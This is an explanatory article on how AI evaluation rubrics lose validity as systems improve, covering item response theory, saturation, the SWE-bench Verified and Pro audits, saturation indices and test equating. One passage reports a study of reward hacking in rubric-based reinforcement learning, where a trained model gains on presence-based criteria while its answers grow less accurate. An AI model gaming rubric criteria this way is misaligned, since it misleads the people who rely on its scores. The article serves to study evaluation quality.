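# Keeping evaluation rubrics valid as AI systems improve: lost discrimination, drift, equating, anchors and rubric refresh

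## What a rubric score means and what can make it go out of date

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a grader uses to score a piece of work. AI developers and researchers use rubrics to score systems on open-ended tasks that can't be graded with an answer key, such as drafting a contract or explaining a spreadsheet. The scores help people rank systems, track progress from year to year and decide whether a system is fit for a given purpose. These uses require a score to keep the same meaning even as the systems change quickly.

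Suppose a team wrote a rubric last year for questions about a client's workbook. It has 20 criteria worth one point each, a realistic number given that *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, averages 19.8 per task. Last year's systems scored 9, 13 and 16, and this year's score 18, 19 and 20 on the unchanged rubric. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the new systems are very good at this work, their training data included the tasks, or the team switched to a more lenient grader.

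### From verdicts to a total

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and in an atomic rubric every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. Many recent AI benchmarks use atomic rubrics.

A good example comes from *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets with 791 criteria in all. One request is to find which codes on a medical form identify patients who are housebound or have arthritis. Its rubric has seven criteria. One reads, in part, that the response "should correctly state all of the housebound-related codes", followed by the codes. Another forbids any wrong code, and a third requires the response to point out that one version of the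 form has no arthritis field.

The grader may be a human expert or a judge model, which is an AI model that applies the rubric. In GDP.xlsx, one judge model grades every system. It reads the response, may open the workbook to check a claim, and must write out its reasoning before scoring each criterion 0 or 1. Judge models make mistakes, but using a single judge at least exposes every system to the same ones.

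Benchmarks turn these verdicts into a number in different ways. The simplest is to take the share of criteria met. One attempt at the medical-form task failed three of the seven criteria, so its share is 4/7, or 0.57. The GDP.xlsx leaderboard gives no partial credit. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so this one fails. Other benchmarks weight the criteria. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, "Creates a complete 45-min lesson plan" adds 10 points, and undesirable features subtract up to 10. *DeliverBench* (2026) also mixes positive and negative weights, then normalizes the sum and limits it to the range from 0 to 100. *KWBench* (2026) gives a response zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise, the response gets 0.40, plus 0.35 times the share of "good-to-have" criteria it meets and 0.25 times the share of "ideal" ones.

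A response that meets 19 of 20 criteria might score 95% or zero, depending on the scoring rule. The rule also affects how long a rubric stays useful. GDP.xlsx rubrics average about 11 criteria. If a system met each of 11 criteria 95% of the time, and failures were independent, it would meet all of them in only 57% of attempts (0.95 to the power 11). Scores under a rule that requires every criterion can therefore still have plenty of room to rise when the share of criteria met is close to 100%.

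### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Whether a score of 19 supports any conclusion is a question of validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies, define validity as how far theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Calling a test valid therefore makes sense only if the interpretation and use are specified. The psychologist Samuel Messick did much to establish this view. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* points out that scores depend on who responds and in what setting as well as on the items, and for that reason calls validity "an evolving property". His *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) adds that validity is a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. A rubric can thus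 go out of date when the test-takers change, even if its text stays the same.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a procedure. The evaluator writes down the inferences that lead from the responses to the conclusion, and the assumptions behind each one, then checks whether they are plausible. More ambitious conclusions need more support. "This system met 19 of these 20 requirements" needs little beyond an accurate grader. "This system is better than the one that scored 18" needs evidence that a one-point gap would persist in a second run, and "this system can do an analyst's job" needs far more evidence. Kane also observes that rejecting a use of a score does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation it was based on. In the opening case, the team may have to stop ranking systems by their scores but can still accurately report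 what each system got right.

According to the 2014 Standards, a test that remains useful need not be withdrawn just because time has passed, but its developers and publishers are responsible for watching for changed conditions and acting on them. Pearson, a test publisher, quotes this passage in its guidance on moving to new editions.

An evaluation's construct is what it sets out to measure, such as skill at reading workbooks. Messick names two ways an assessment can fail to measure its construct. It can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance), as when scores on a mathematics test depend on reading speed.

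Specialists dispute parts of this account. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it in a given way. Denny Borsboom offers a rival, causal definition, under which a measure is valid if the construct exists and differences in it produce differences in the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, adopts this definition but still relies on gathering evidence in Messick's manner, because different causal structures can produce identical data. For someone maintaining a rubric, the dispute changes the vocabulary more than the work. Cizek's separation of meaning from use is still worth keeping, because the interpretation of a score and the case for using it can fail at different times.

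### A criterion as a test item

Item response theory is the branch of test statistics that models each result as a product of the test-taker and the item together. An item is any separately scored unit: a question, a task or a criterion. The version most useful here has two parameters per item. van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces it to work by Lord in 1952, which used a slightly different curve. For a criterion in a rubric it reads:

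P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the system meets the criterion, exp is the exponential function, and θ (theta) is the system's ability. The criterion's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability, and P is exactly one half when θ equals b. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. For a criterion with b = 0 and a = 1.5, and a system with θ = 1, exp(−1.5) is 0.223, so P = 1/1.223, or about 0.82. If a were 0.5, P would be only about 0.62, because the chance of success would rise more slowly with ability.

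The formula depends only on θ − b, the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Abilities estimated separately from two rubrics are therefore not on the same scale until equating links them.

A pass/fail criterion fits this model because it yields a separate 0 or 1, and because criteria within one rubric differ in difficulty, as exam questions do. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested three models on five clinical cases with 184 criteria. The models met 32% to 42% of the criteria that clinicians had weighted as critical and 80% to 90% of the least important ones. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-parameter formula directly, treating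 each criterion as an exam question. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) derives a graded version for graders who award several levels instead of pass or fail. With only two levels, it reduces to the two-parameter model.

This fit requires that one main ability lie behind all the verdicts and that a more able system always have a better chance of meeting each criterion. The verdicts must also be locally independent, meaning that once a system's ability is known, its result on one criterion gives no further information about its result on another. Real rubrics can fall short of all these conditions. In the medical-form task, a response that misses a housebound code fails the criterion requiring all eight codes and very likely the one requiring all their values. The failed attempt missed both criteria. An empty response would meet 263 of the 791 criteria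 in GDP.xlsx, because those criteria only forbid an error or apply only if the response contains something to check. On such criteria, a weak system that attempts little can beat a better one that attempts more.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Their model uses the quality of each response where the formula above uses the ability of a system. On a typical criterion, the prediction ranked a passing response above a failing one 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria therefore have something in common, but much of each verdict is specific to its criterion. With all criteria pooled, the model reached 79.5%, compared with 69.3% for a plain average of the other verdicts. Most of the model's advantage seems to come from knowing which criteria are hard, since a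 version that gave every criterion the same discrimination reached 79.4%.

That last comparison is a reason for caution about the *a* values that benchmarks publish, and *CalibratedRubric* also warns that estimates of them from a short leaderboard are imprecise. The concept is still worth explaining, because discrimination is easy to confuse with points. Discrimination is how well a criterion tells systems apart, whereas points reflect how much it ought to count, so an essential criterion can be useless for telling systems apart. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial modelling, has some criteria that an agent can satisfy largely by preserving material already in the file, and its designers expect those to separate strong agents from weak ones less well.

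### Three questions about an old rubric

The team with scores of 18, 19 and 20 needs to know whether the score still separates systems, whether it still means what it meant last year, and whether it still measures the intended construct. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and each failure needs a different repair, although people often describe them all as a "broken" benchmark.

In the most benign version of the opening case, the judge is the same, the new systems never saw the tasks, and the criteria still describe what a client wants. A score of 19 still means what it always did, and it reflects real skill with workbooks. The team has lost only the ability to choose between the systems, because one more run could reverse their order. Evaluators call this saturation.

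Suppose the team replaces two criteria that the systems that scored 9, 13 and 16 all met with two harder ones that none of them meets. The scores fall to 7, 11 and 14. The order and gaps stay the same, and the rubric still tests how well systems read workbooks. But a 14 this year is equivalent to a 16 last year, so a chart with both years on one axis would show a decline that never happened. A stricter grader could have the same effect without any edit to the rubric. Both changes are drift, a change in what a score means that comes from the items, the graders or the conditions rather than from ability.

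A benchmark can have excellent statistics and still fail to measure its construct. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. Its items came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that were trained on that site. The scores separate the models and stay stable, but they measure memory for particular solutions. A rubric can also gradually stop measuring the intended construct because people start to want something else from it. GDP.xlsx grades only the written answer and, by design, ignores any file the agent produces. If a company moved from asking questions about workbooks to having agents build them, but still read the score as "spreadsheet skill", the score would cover less and less of what the company means by the phrase.

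These faults often occur together, and total scores aren't enough to distinguish them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer group scores markedly higher despite the harder test. The models could be better or the questions could have leaked, and the paper argues that nobody can say which without results for each item. For a rubric, this means keeping the full table of verdicts, with one row per system and one column per criterion. In the opening case, such a table would show whether the few missing points all fall on the same two criteria. Publishing the criteria along with the verdicts is risky because public tasks can end up in training data, and Garre and colleagues withhold 67 of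 their 70 tasks for that reason. As a compromise, releasing only the verdicts would let outsiders estimate how hard each criterion is, though not judge whether it measures the right thing.

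## Why criteria stop separating stronger systems

A criterion that every system meets adds the same amount to every total, so it can't affect the ranking. Criteria usually reach that state gradually. As systems improve, each verdict provides less information about which of two systems is better, and item response theory can quantify the loss.

### How much one criterion reveals

In the two-parameter model, P is the chance that a system of ability θ meets a criterion. A small rise in ability changes P by the slope of the curve, which works out to aP(1 − P). The verdict is also noisy, because a result that is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise has variance P(1 − P). Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is in this case the squared slope divided by the variance:

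I(θ) = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer formula that allows for lucky guesses and for items that even the best systems sometimes fail. Without those two allowances, it reduces to this one.

P(1 − P) is greatest when P is one half, so a criterion is most informative about systems whose ability matches its difficulty. When a criterion is far too easy or far too hard, its verdict tells us little because we could have predicted it.

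For locally independent criteria, the information adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.5 therefore takes a total of 4. For criteria with a = 1 and b = 0, the figures are:

| Ability | Chance of meeting a criterion | Information per criterion | Criteria needed for a standard error of 0.5 | Expected score on 20 criteria |
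|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 16 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 21 | 14.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 39 | 17.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 89 | 19.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 227 | 19.64 |

With 20 such criteria, raising ability from 0 to 1 adds an average of 4.6 points to the score, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.6. Suppose two systems one unit apart each attempt the task once. At abilities 0 and 1, the better system scores higher about nine times in ten. At 3 and 4, it scores higher only half the time, with ties in 37% of cases and the weaker system ahead in 13%. The system at ability 4 gets a perfect 20 about 70% of the time, and a perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. A team that sees scores of 18, 19 and 20 may well be seeing this ceiling effect.

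Keeping the criteria with the highest discrimination (a) may not help separate stronger systems, because steeper curves flatten sooner. At ability 0, a criterion with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1, but it gives less at ability 2 (0.071 against 0.105) and almost none at ability 4 (0.001 against 0.018).

Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they ran 12 models on 11 real benchmarks containing 41,871 items, then selected subsets of 1,000 items by different rules. The most discriminating items spread the full group of models widely, but when the researchers excluded the weaker models, the variance of the stronger models' scores on those items was zero to four decimal places. The items with the most information ranked the strong models much as human preference leaderboards do, with a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items. The reported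 correlations are all consistent with a comparison of only seven models, so the exact values are fragile, but the contrast is what the formula predicts.

Even the harder benchmarks in that study used items with a difficulty of about 1 to test models with abilities above 3. To compare strong systems, evaluators need items near those systems' level. METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, has run short of long tasks for this reason.

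The same mismatch can occur in a rubric. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) fits the two-parameter model to a five-criterion rubric for judging how relevant documents are to a search query. On one collection, the rubric was most informative about documents ranked below the top ten. Dropping one criterion moved the rubric's precision closer to the top of the ranking.

### What is special about rubrics

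Many criteria test only whether a response contains something. In the medical-form rubric, a passing mention of the missing arthritis field earns the same point as a careful explanation of what the gap means for the client. Once every system mentions the missing field, the criterion can't separate them, however much their explanations differ.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score well on medical and science rubrics. Even when an accurate grader supplied the training scores, judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model gained mainly on completeness and on presence-based criteria like the one about the arthritis field, while its responses became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The evidence linking this decline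 to presence-based criteria is correlational, but it suggests that a rubric can keep rewarding additions after they stop improving responses.

Point scales have a similar problem at their top level. On a scale of 1 to 5, two responses that both meet the standard for a 5 will tie, even if one is much better. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, compared judge models' scores for emotional-support conversations with the human supporters' own ratings from 1 to 5. Agreement was about 0.40 by a formula that ignores ties and 0.15 by one that allows for them. These are different coefficients, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the effect of ties, but Huang and colleagues attribute the low figure to ratings bunched at the top of the scale.

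Better wording can sometimes help. The same team rewrote a rubric so that judges had to count specific things, which reduced the spread between strong judges' scores by 85%. The rewrite barely changed a weak judge's scores, because a judge can't score a difference it can't detect, however the rubric is worded.

Another cause is how people choose criteria. *Rubricon* (2026), an automated method for writing rubrics, relies mainly on the difference in how often stronger and weaker models meet a criterion. It also turns defects found in responses into new criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) makes a good case for trying criteria out in this way, as it found that testing candidate criteria on six responses of strong, medium and weak quality worked better than asking a model to write discriminating criteria.

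But these tests select criteria that suit the systems available at the time. If a weak system has ability −1, a strong one has ability 1, and a = 1 throughout, a criterion of difficulty 0 separates their success rates by 46 percentage points, and one of difficulty 3 by only 10. A selection rule based on this gap would therefore favor the easier criterion. For a later system at ability 4, the harder criterion would be 11 times as informative as the easier one.

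A rubric that mixes difficulties measures current systems somewhat less precisely but can still measure their successors. Twenty criteria of difficulty 0 give a standard error of about 0.45 at ability 0 and 1.7 at ability 4. Replacing ten of them with criteria of difficulty 3 raises the error at ability 0 to about 0.58 and lowers the error at ability 4 to about 0.68. Citing earlier work, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) makes the related point that criteria should distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, as well as correct from incorrect.

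It is difficult to write criteria that recognize an excellent response if nobody has seen one yet. A team that writes a rubric after reading responses that score 9, 13 and 16 will list what those responses got right or wrong. It may not think to reward a response for noticing that the client's question rests on a false assumption, because no system has done so. When a system does, the rubric gives no credit for it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats coverage, the share of relevant qualities that a rubric captures, as separate from discriminative power. Here a gap in coverage causes the loss of discrimination, so reweighting the existing criteria will not fix it.

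Adding criteria helps only if they address a difference that the existing ones miss. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests whether medical rubrics can detect hallucinations that other models have inserted into responses. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 2 to 31 criteria per question in this analysis, longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but their ability to tell the responses apart improved at first and then levelled off.

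Developers who use rubrics as training rewards have the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe the reward signal as dense at low and middling quality but weakening near the ceiling.

### Other reasons for bunched scores

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the maximum the benchmark allows. They call it stagnation when the scores bunch together well below that maximum.

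Five systems might all score 11 out of 20 on the workbook rubric because none can read a particular file format. Rewriting the criteria would then be a mistake, because they still describe something the systems can't do, and scores may spread out again with the next generation. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later ended.

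Scores near the ceiling can also mean that systems have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, and good news if the benchmark is valid. But it is hard to tell whether systems have mastered the task or only the criteria. One way to check is to compare top responses without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. If experts consistently prefer one of two responses that both score 20, the rubric leaves out something that affects their judgment.

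Looking at criteria separately also helps, because a total can hide a large change in one of them. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale for knowing when not to give advice, while the average over all nine qualities was only 0.32 points lower.

Contamination, meaning that a system's training data included the test material, can push scores towards the ceiling without any gain in ability. Faulty scoring can lower scores without any loss of ability. If the scoring rejects correct answers on 16% of tasks, a flawless system will score 84%, and excellent systems clustered just below that figure will seem to have stopped improving. When a benchmark has both faults, they partly cancel out, which makes the score very hard to interpret.

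### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had both. Each task gives a system a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project. The system writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it, and the fix must pass every test, so the tests work like a rubric that gives no partial credit. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from the original SWE-bench, with three software engineers reviewing each of 1,699 candidate tasks to screen out faulty ones.

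Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks:

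- In 35.5%, the tests demanded specific details of implementation. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three that the original programmer fixed together.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

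These percentages amount to 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. If no system could pass any of the 82, the maximum score would be about 84%, and the leaders, at 80.9%, would have been close to it.

Once systems reliably solve the easy tasks, only the tasks they still fail can separate them, and faulty tasks collect in that group. In the audit, faulty tasks made up 59% of those that o3 struggled with. The items that the formula rates as most informative can therefore be the least trustworthy, unless someone checks them for faults.

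GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for memorization more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, across 15 turns per task. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, a separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not revealed too much. The exercise shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

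OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting the scores. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, still publishes results on 484 of the tasks, with the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but the recommendation lasted only a few months. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). The Decoder describes one case in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

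OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If all of those were impossible to pass, no system could have scored above 70%. The 80.3% score was possible partly because "broken" includes tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Memorization may explain some of the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a lower range from an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

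OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no successor. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026), an article on a developer's personal site, dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and concludes that coding agents no longer had a consensus benchmark. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* lists DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as contenders. Another new benchmark is *SWE-Bench ProMax*, on which the best model solves 41.2% of tasks. Scores therefore have room to rise, but they also had room on SWE-bench Pro at 23.3%, and a low score doesn't show that the tests are sound.

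### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to measure saturation. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers and from widely cited papers, and kept 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, both as proportions. If n is the number of test items, their index, S, is:

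SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α}, with α = 0.5 by default

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the gap, and R is the gap divided by SE. S equals 1 when the top five systems tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. In the study, S counts as high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. Saturation is high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high on 14 of those.

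The usual formula for a standard error divides by n, which corresponds to an exponent of α = 1. With α = 0.5, a benchmark of 400 items is treated as if it had 20. Akhtar and colleagues introduced this adjustment because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise get tiny standard errors and very low index values.

The discount alone can change a benchmark's rating from low to high saturation. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best and fifth-best systems score 0.95 and 0.92. Without the discount, the standard error is 0.017 and the index is 0.05, which counts as low saturation. With the default discount, the standard error is 0.078 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high.

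In the second result, the gap is 1.72 standard errors, below the 1.96 that the paper uses as the 95% threshold for telling systems apart. A benchmark can therefore get a "low" rating even when its top five systems are statistically indistinguishable.

The study's own sensitivity analysis points the same way:

| Change in settings | Rank correlation of the indices | Benchmarks that stay in the same band |
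|---|---|---|
| Top three systems instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated is fairly stable, but 49 of the 60 change band when the index uses the full test size (α = 1). Although most move only to a neighboring band, as Akhtar and colleagues note, the headline figure of 29 depends on where the boundaries fall. Using the full test size can only lower an index, so that figure would be at most 29 at α = 1. The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of the share that are saturated.

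Some discount makes sense for rubrics because criteria within a task overlap. GDP.xlsx has 791 criteria in 70 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the effective number of items should be between about 70 and 791, depending on how closely the verdicts within a task agree. The default formula gives 28. Rubric maintainers can do better by estimating the error directly from repeated runs and the variation between tasks.

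The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. It takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top system is always at that ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, so at least one of their 29 "saturated" benchmarks doesn't meet their full definition.

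Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of benchmarks with a high index rises from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five years old, though this trend alone is not statistically significant. Larger tests have lower indices, partly because the formula includes test size (n) and always gives a larger test a lower index for the same gap between the top scores. The advice to use larger tests is sound because more items improve precision, but the correlation adds little independent support for it.

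The study did not find that keeping test data private measurably protected benchmarks. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single benchmark shifts that group's rate by 25 percentage points. Another version of the paper lists 8 private benchmarks. With so few cases, the study could have missed a substantial effect.

The comparison by answer format covers more benchmarks, 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended of similar age, and also shows no meaningful difference in saturation. Moving from multiple choice to free-form answers evidently doesn't keep a benchmark useful for longer. The result is weaker evidence about rubrics, because the open-ended group includes benchmarks such as MATH-500, whose mathematics problems have definite answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that age may still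 explain part of this difference.

The index does not measure a benchmark's quality, as SWE-bench Verified shows. In a June 2026 list of developers' own figures, reproduced by Wombatech, the best score is 95.0% and the fifth-best is 80.9%. These give an index of 0.11, or low saturation, four months after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. The systems ranked fifth to ninth, which span 0.4 points, would give 0.999 on their own. If the 95.0% is right and covers all 500 tasks, the leading system failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found to be faulty. The benchmark was separating systems again, but nobody could tell from the scores how much of the gap was due to programming skill.

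## Equating: making scores from two versions interchangeable

When a team rewrites a rubric that no longer separates systems, the new version will almost never be exactly as hard as the old one. School testing has the same problem every year. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes a 40-item test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with different questions each year. The second year's questions may have been easier, its students may have been better, or both.

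Rescaling the scores so that every group has the same average doesn't solve the problem, because a student then gains by taking the test alongside weaker students, and the average can never show progress. The SAT, a US college admissions test, was scaled this way from 1926 to 1939. Dorans (2002) recounts in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* that by 1940 it was clear the system was unfair to anyone who took the test with a more able group. An AI leaderboard that reports only how often a system beats its current rivals has the same flaw.

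Equating estimates how much harder one version is than the other and adjusts the scores for the difference. If it succeeds, a converted score can replace a score on the original version for any purpose (Moses, 2025, *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*). Testing programs use it on versions meant to be equally hard, so it only has to correct unintended differences in difficulty.

### Weaker kinds of link

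Linking is any method of relating scores on two tests, and equating is the strictest kind. Concordance, prediction and vertical scaling are weaker kinds.

A concordance is a table that matches scores on two similar but distinct tests, such as the SAT and the ACT. The arithmetic can be the same as for equating, but the result depends on who took the tests. In one SAT–ACT concordance, the matching scores differ between women and men, largely because math makes up half of the SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total. A concordance between two AI benchmarks could likewise differ between general models and models trained mainly for coding.

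Prediction estimates a test-taker's score on one test from their score on another. It minimizes average error for the group that supplied the data, but may work badly for other groups.

Vertical scaling puts tests for widely different ability levels on one scale. Schools use it to follow children from grade to grade. Kolen points out that a third-grader and a sixth-grader answer different questions, so their scores aren't interchangeable even though they share a scale.

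Vertical scales also depend on how people build them. If schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, a scale based on division questions will show more growth in those grades than in grades 5 and 6. Moses describes several scales from the 1980s on which the spread of scores shrank in higher grades, so weaker students seemed to be catching up. Researchers suspected the estimation methods of the time, among other causes, but never settled the question. On a scale for AI systems, a similar artifact could make weaker developers seem to be catching up with the leaders.

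### The five requirements

Specialists usually list five conditions that a link must meet to count as equating:

- Same construct: both versions measure the same quality.
- Equal reliability: chance affects scores on both versions to the same degree. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers.
- Symmetry: converting a score from new to old and back again returns the original score.
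- Equity: test-takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one version.
- Population invariance: the conversion comes out the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data.

The equity requirement comes from the psychometrician Frederic Lord, whose 1977 definition makes the choice of version "a matter of indifference to each examinee" (quoted in Cook and Eignor, 1991, *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*). In practice, a test-taker's converted scores should have the same average (first-order equity) and the same spread (second-order equity) as that test-taker's scores on the original version.

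Accounts differ on who contributed the other requirements. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on the site rasch.org, notes that some writers credit Lord with every requirement except equal reliability, while Dorans and Holland credit him only with equity. It describes equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement. Kolen and Brennan, whose textbook is a standard reference, require developers to build both versions to the same specifications.

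Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, made it possible to check population invariance by computing the conversion separately for each subgroup and measuring how far the results differ. Moses reports that Kolen and Brennan later warned that an average of these differences can hide a large disagreement between two subgroups, and suggested comparing the subgroups directly.

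The list in Moses has a sixth requirement, that both versions be given under the same conditions. Even a change of medium can matter. In studies of large school surveys, fourth- and eighth-graders found some items harder on a screen than on paper. For an AI evaluation, the conditions include the judge model, the tools the system may use and the number of attempts.

No real pair of tests meets all these requirements perfectly, which is why the Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) calls equity a tenet instead of a requirement. Small violations may be harmless, so it helps to measure how large they are and identify which test-takers they affect.

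### Collecting the data

To equate two versions, a team needs data that separate the difficulty of the versions from the ability of the test-takers. Three main designs provide such data.

In the single-group design, everyone takes both versions. In Kolen's example, the same students average 72 on Form 1 of a 100-item test and 77 on Form 2, so Form 2 is about five points easier. Students may tire or improve with practice, so half of them take Form 2 first.

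This design suits AI systems. An evaluator can start every attempt in a fresh session, which removes fatigue and practice effects, and can repeat attempts cheaply. The main limits are that there are few different systems and that older ones may no longer be available to run.

In the random-groups design, each test-taker gets one version at random. The two groups will have nearly the same average ability when there are thousands of students, but with only 12 AI systems, one group of six could easily be much stronger than the other.

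In the third design, different groups take different versions that share some items. Suppose Group A averages 72 on Form 1 and Group B averages 77 on Form 2, the same averages as before. On the 20 items common to both forms, Group A averages 13 (65%) and Group B 15 (75%). Group B is 10 percentage points better on the common items but only 5 points better overall, which suggests that Form 2 is about five points *harder*. Kolen warns that this reasoning is a simplification and that a full equating might reverse the conclusion. The comparison depends on whether the common items represent the whole test and work the same way in both groups.

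If two versions have no items in common, background information can sometimes replace them. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) adjusts for students' background, such as type of school and score on another exam. This only works if students with the same background would have the same distribution of scores in either group. If the other exam also changed between groups, the method equates that exam first. In simulations, this extra step reduced bias, especially when the other exam strongly predicted the main score. Anyone using a second benchmark to compare two generations of AI systems would also need to check whether that benchmark had changed.

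### Linear and equipercentile methods

Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the average. If x is a score on the new version, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation on each version for the same population, then:

score on old scale = M(old) + [S(old) / S(new)] × [x − M(new)]

Suppose a group of systems averages 14 on an old rubric, with a standard deviation of 3, and 10 on a new one, with a standard deviation of 4. A new score of 14 is one standard deviation above average, so it converts to 17 on the old rubric. Converting 17 back to the new rubric gives 14, as symmetry requires.

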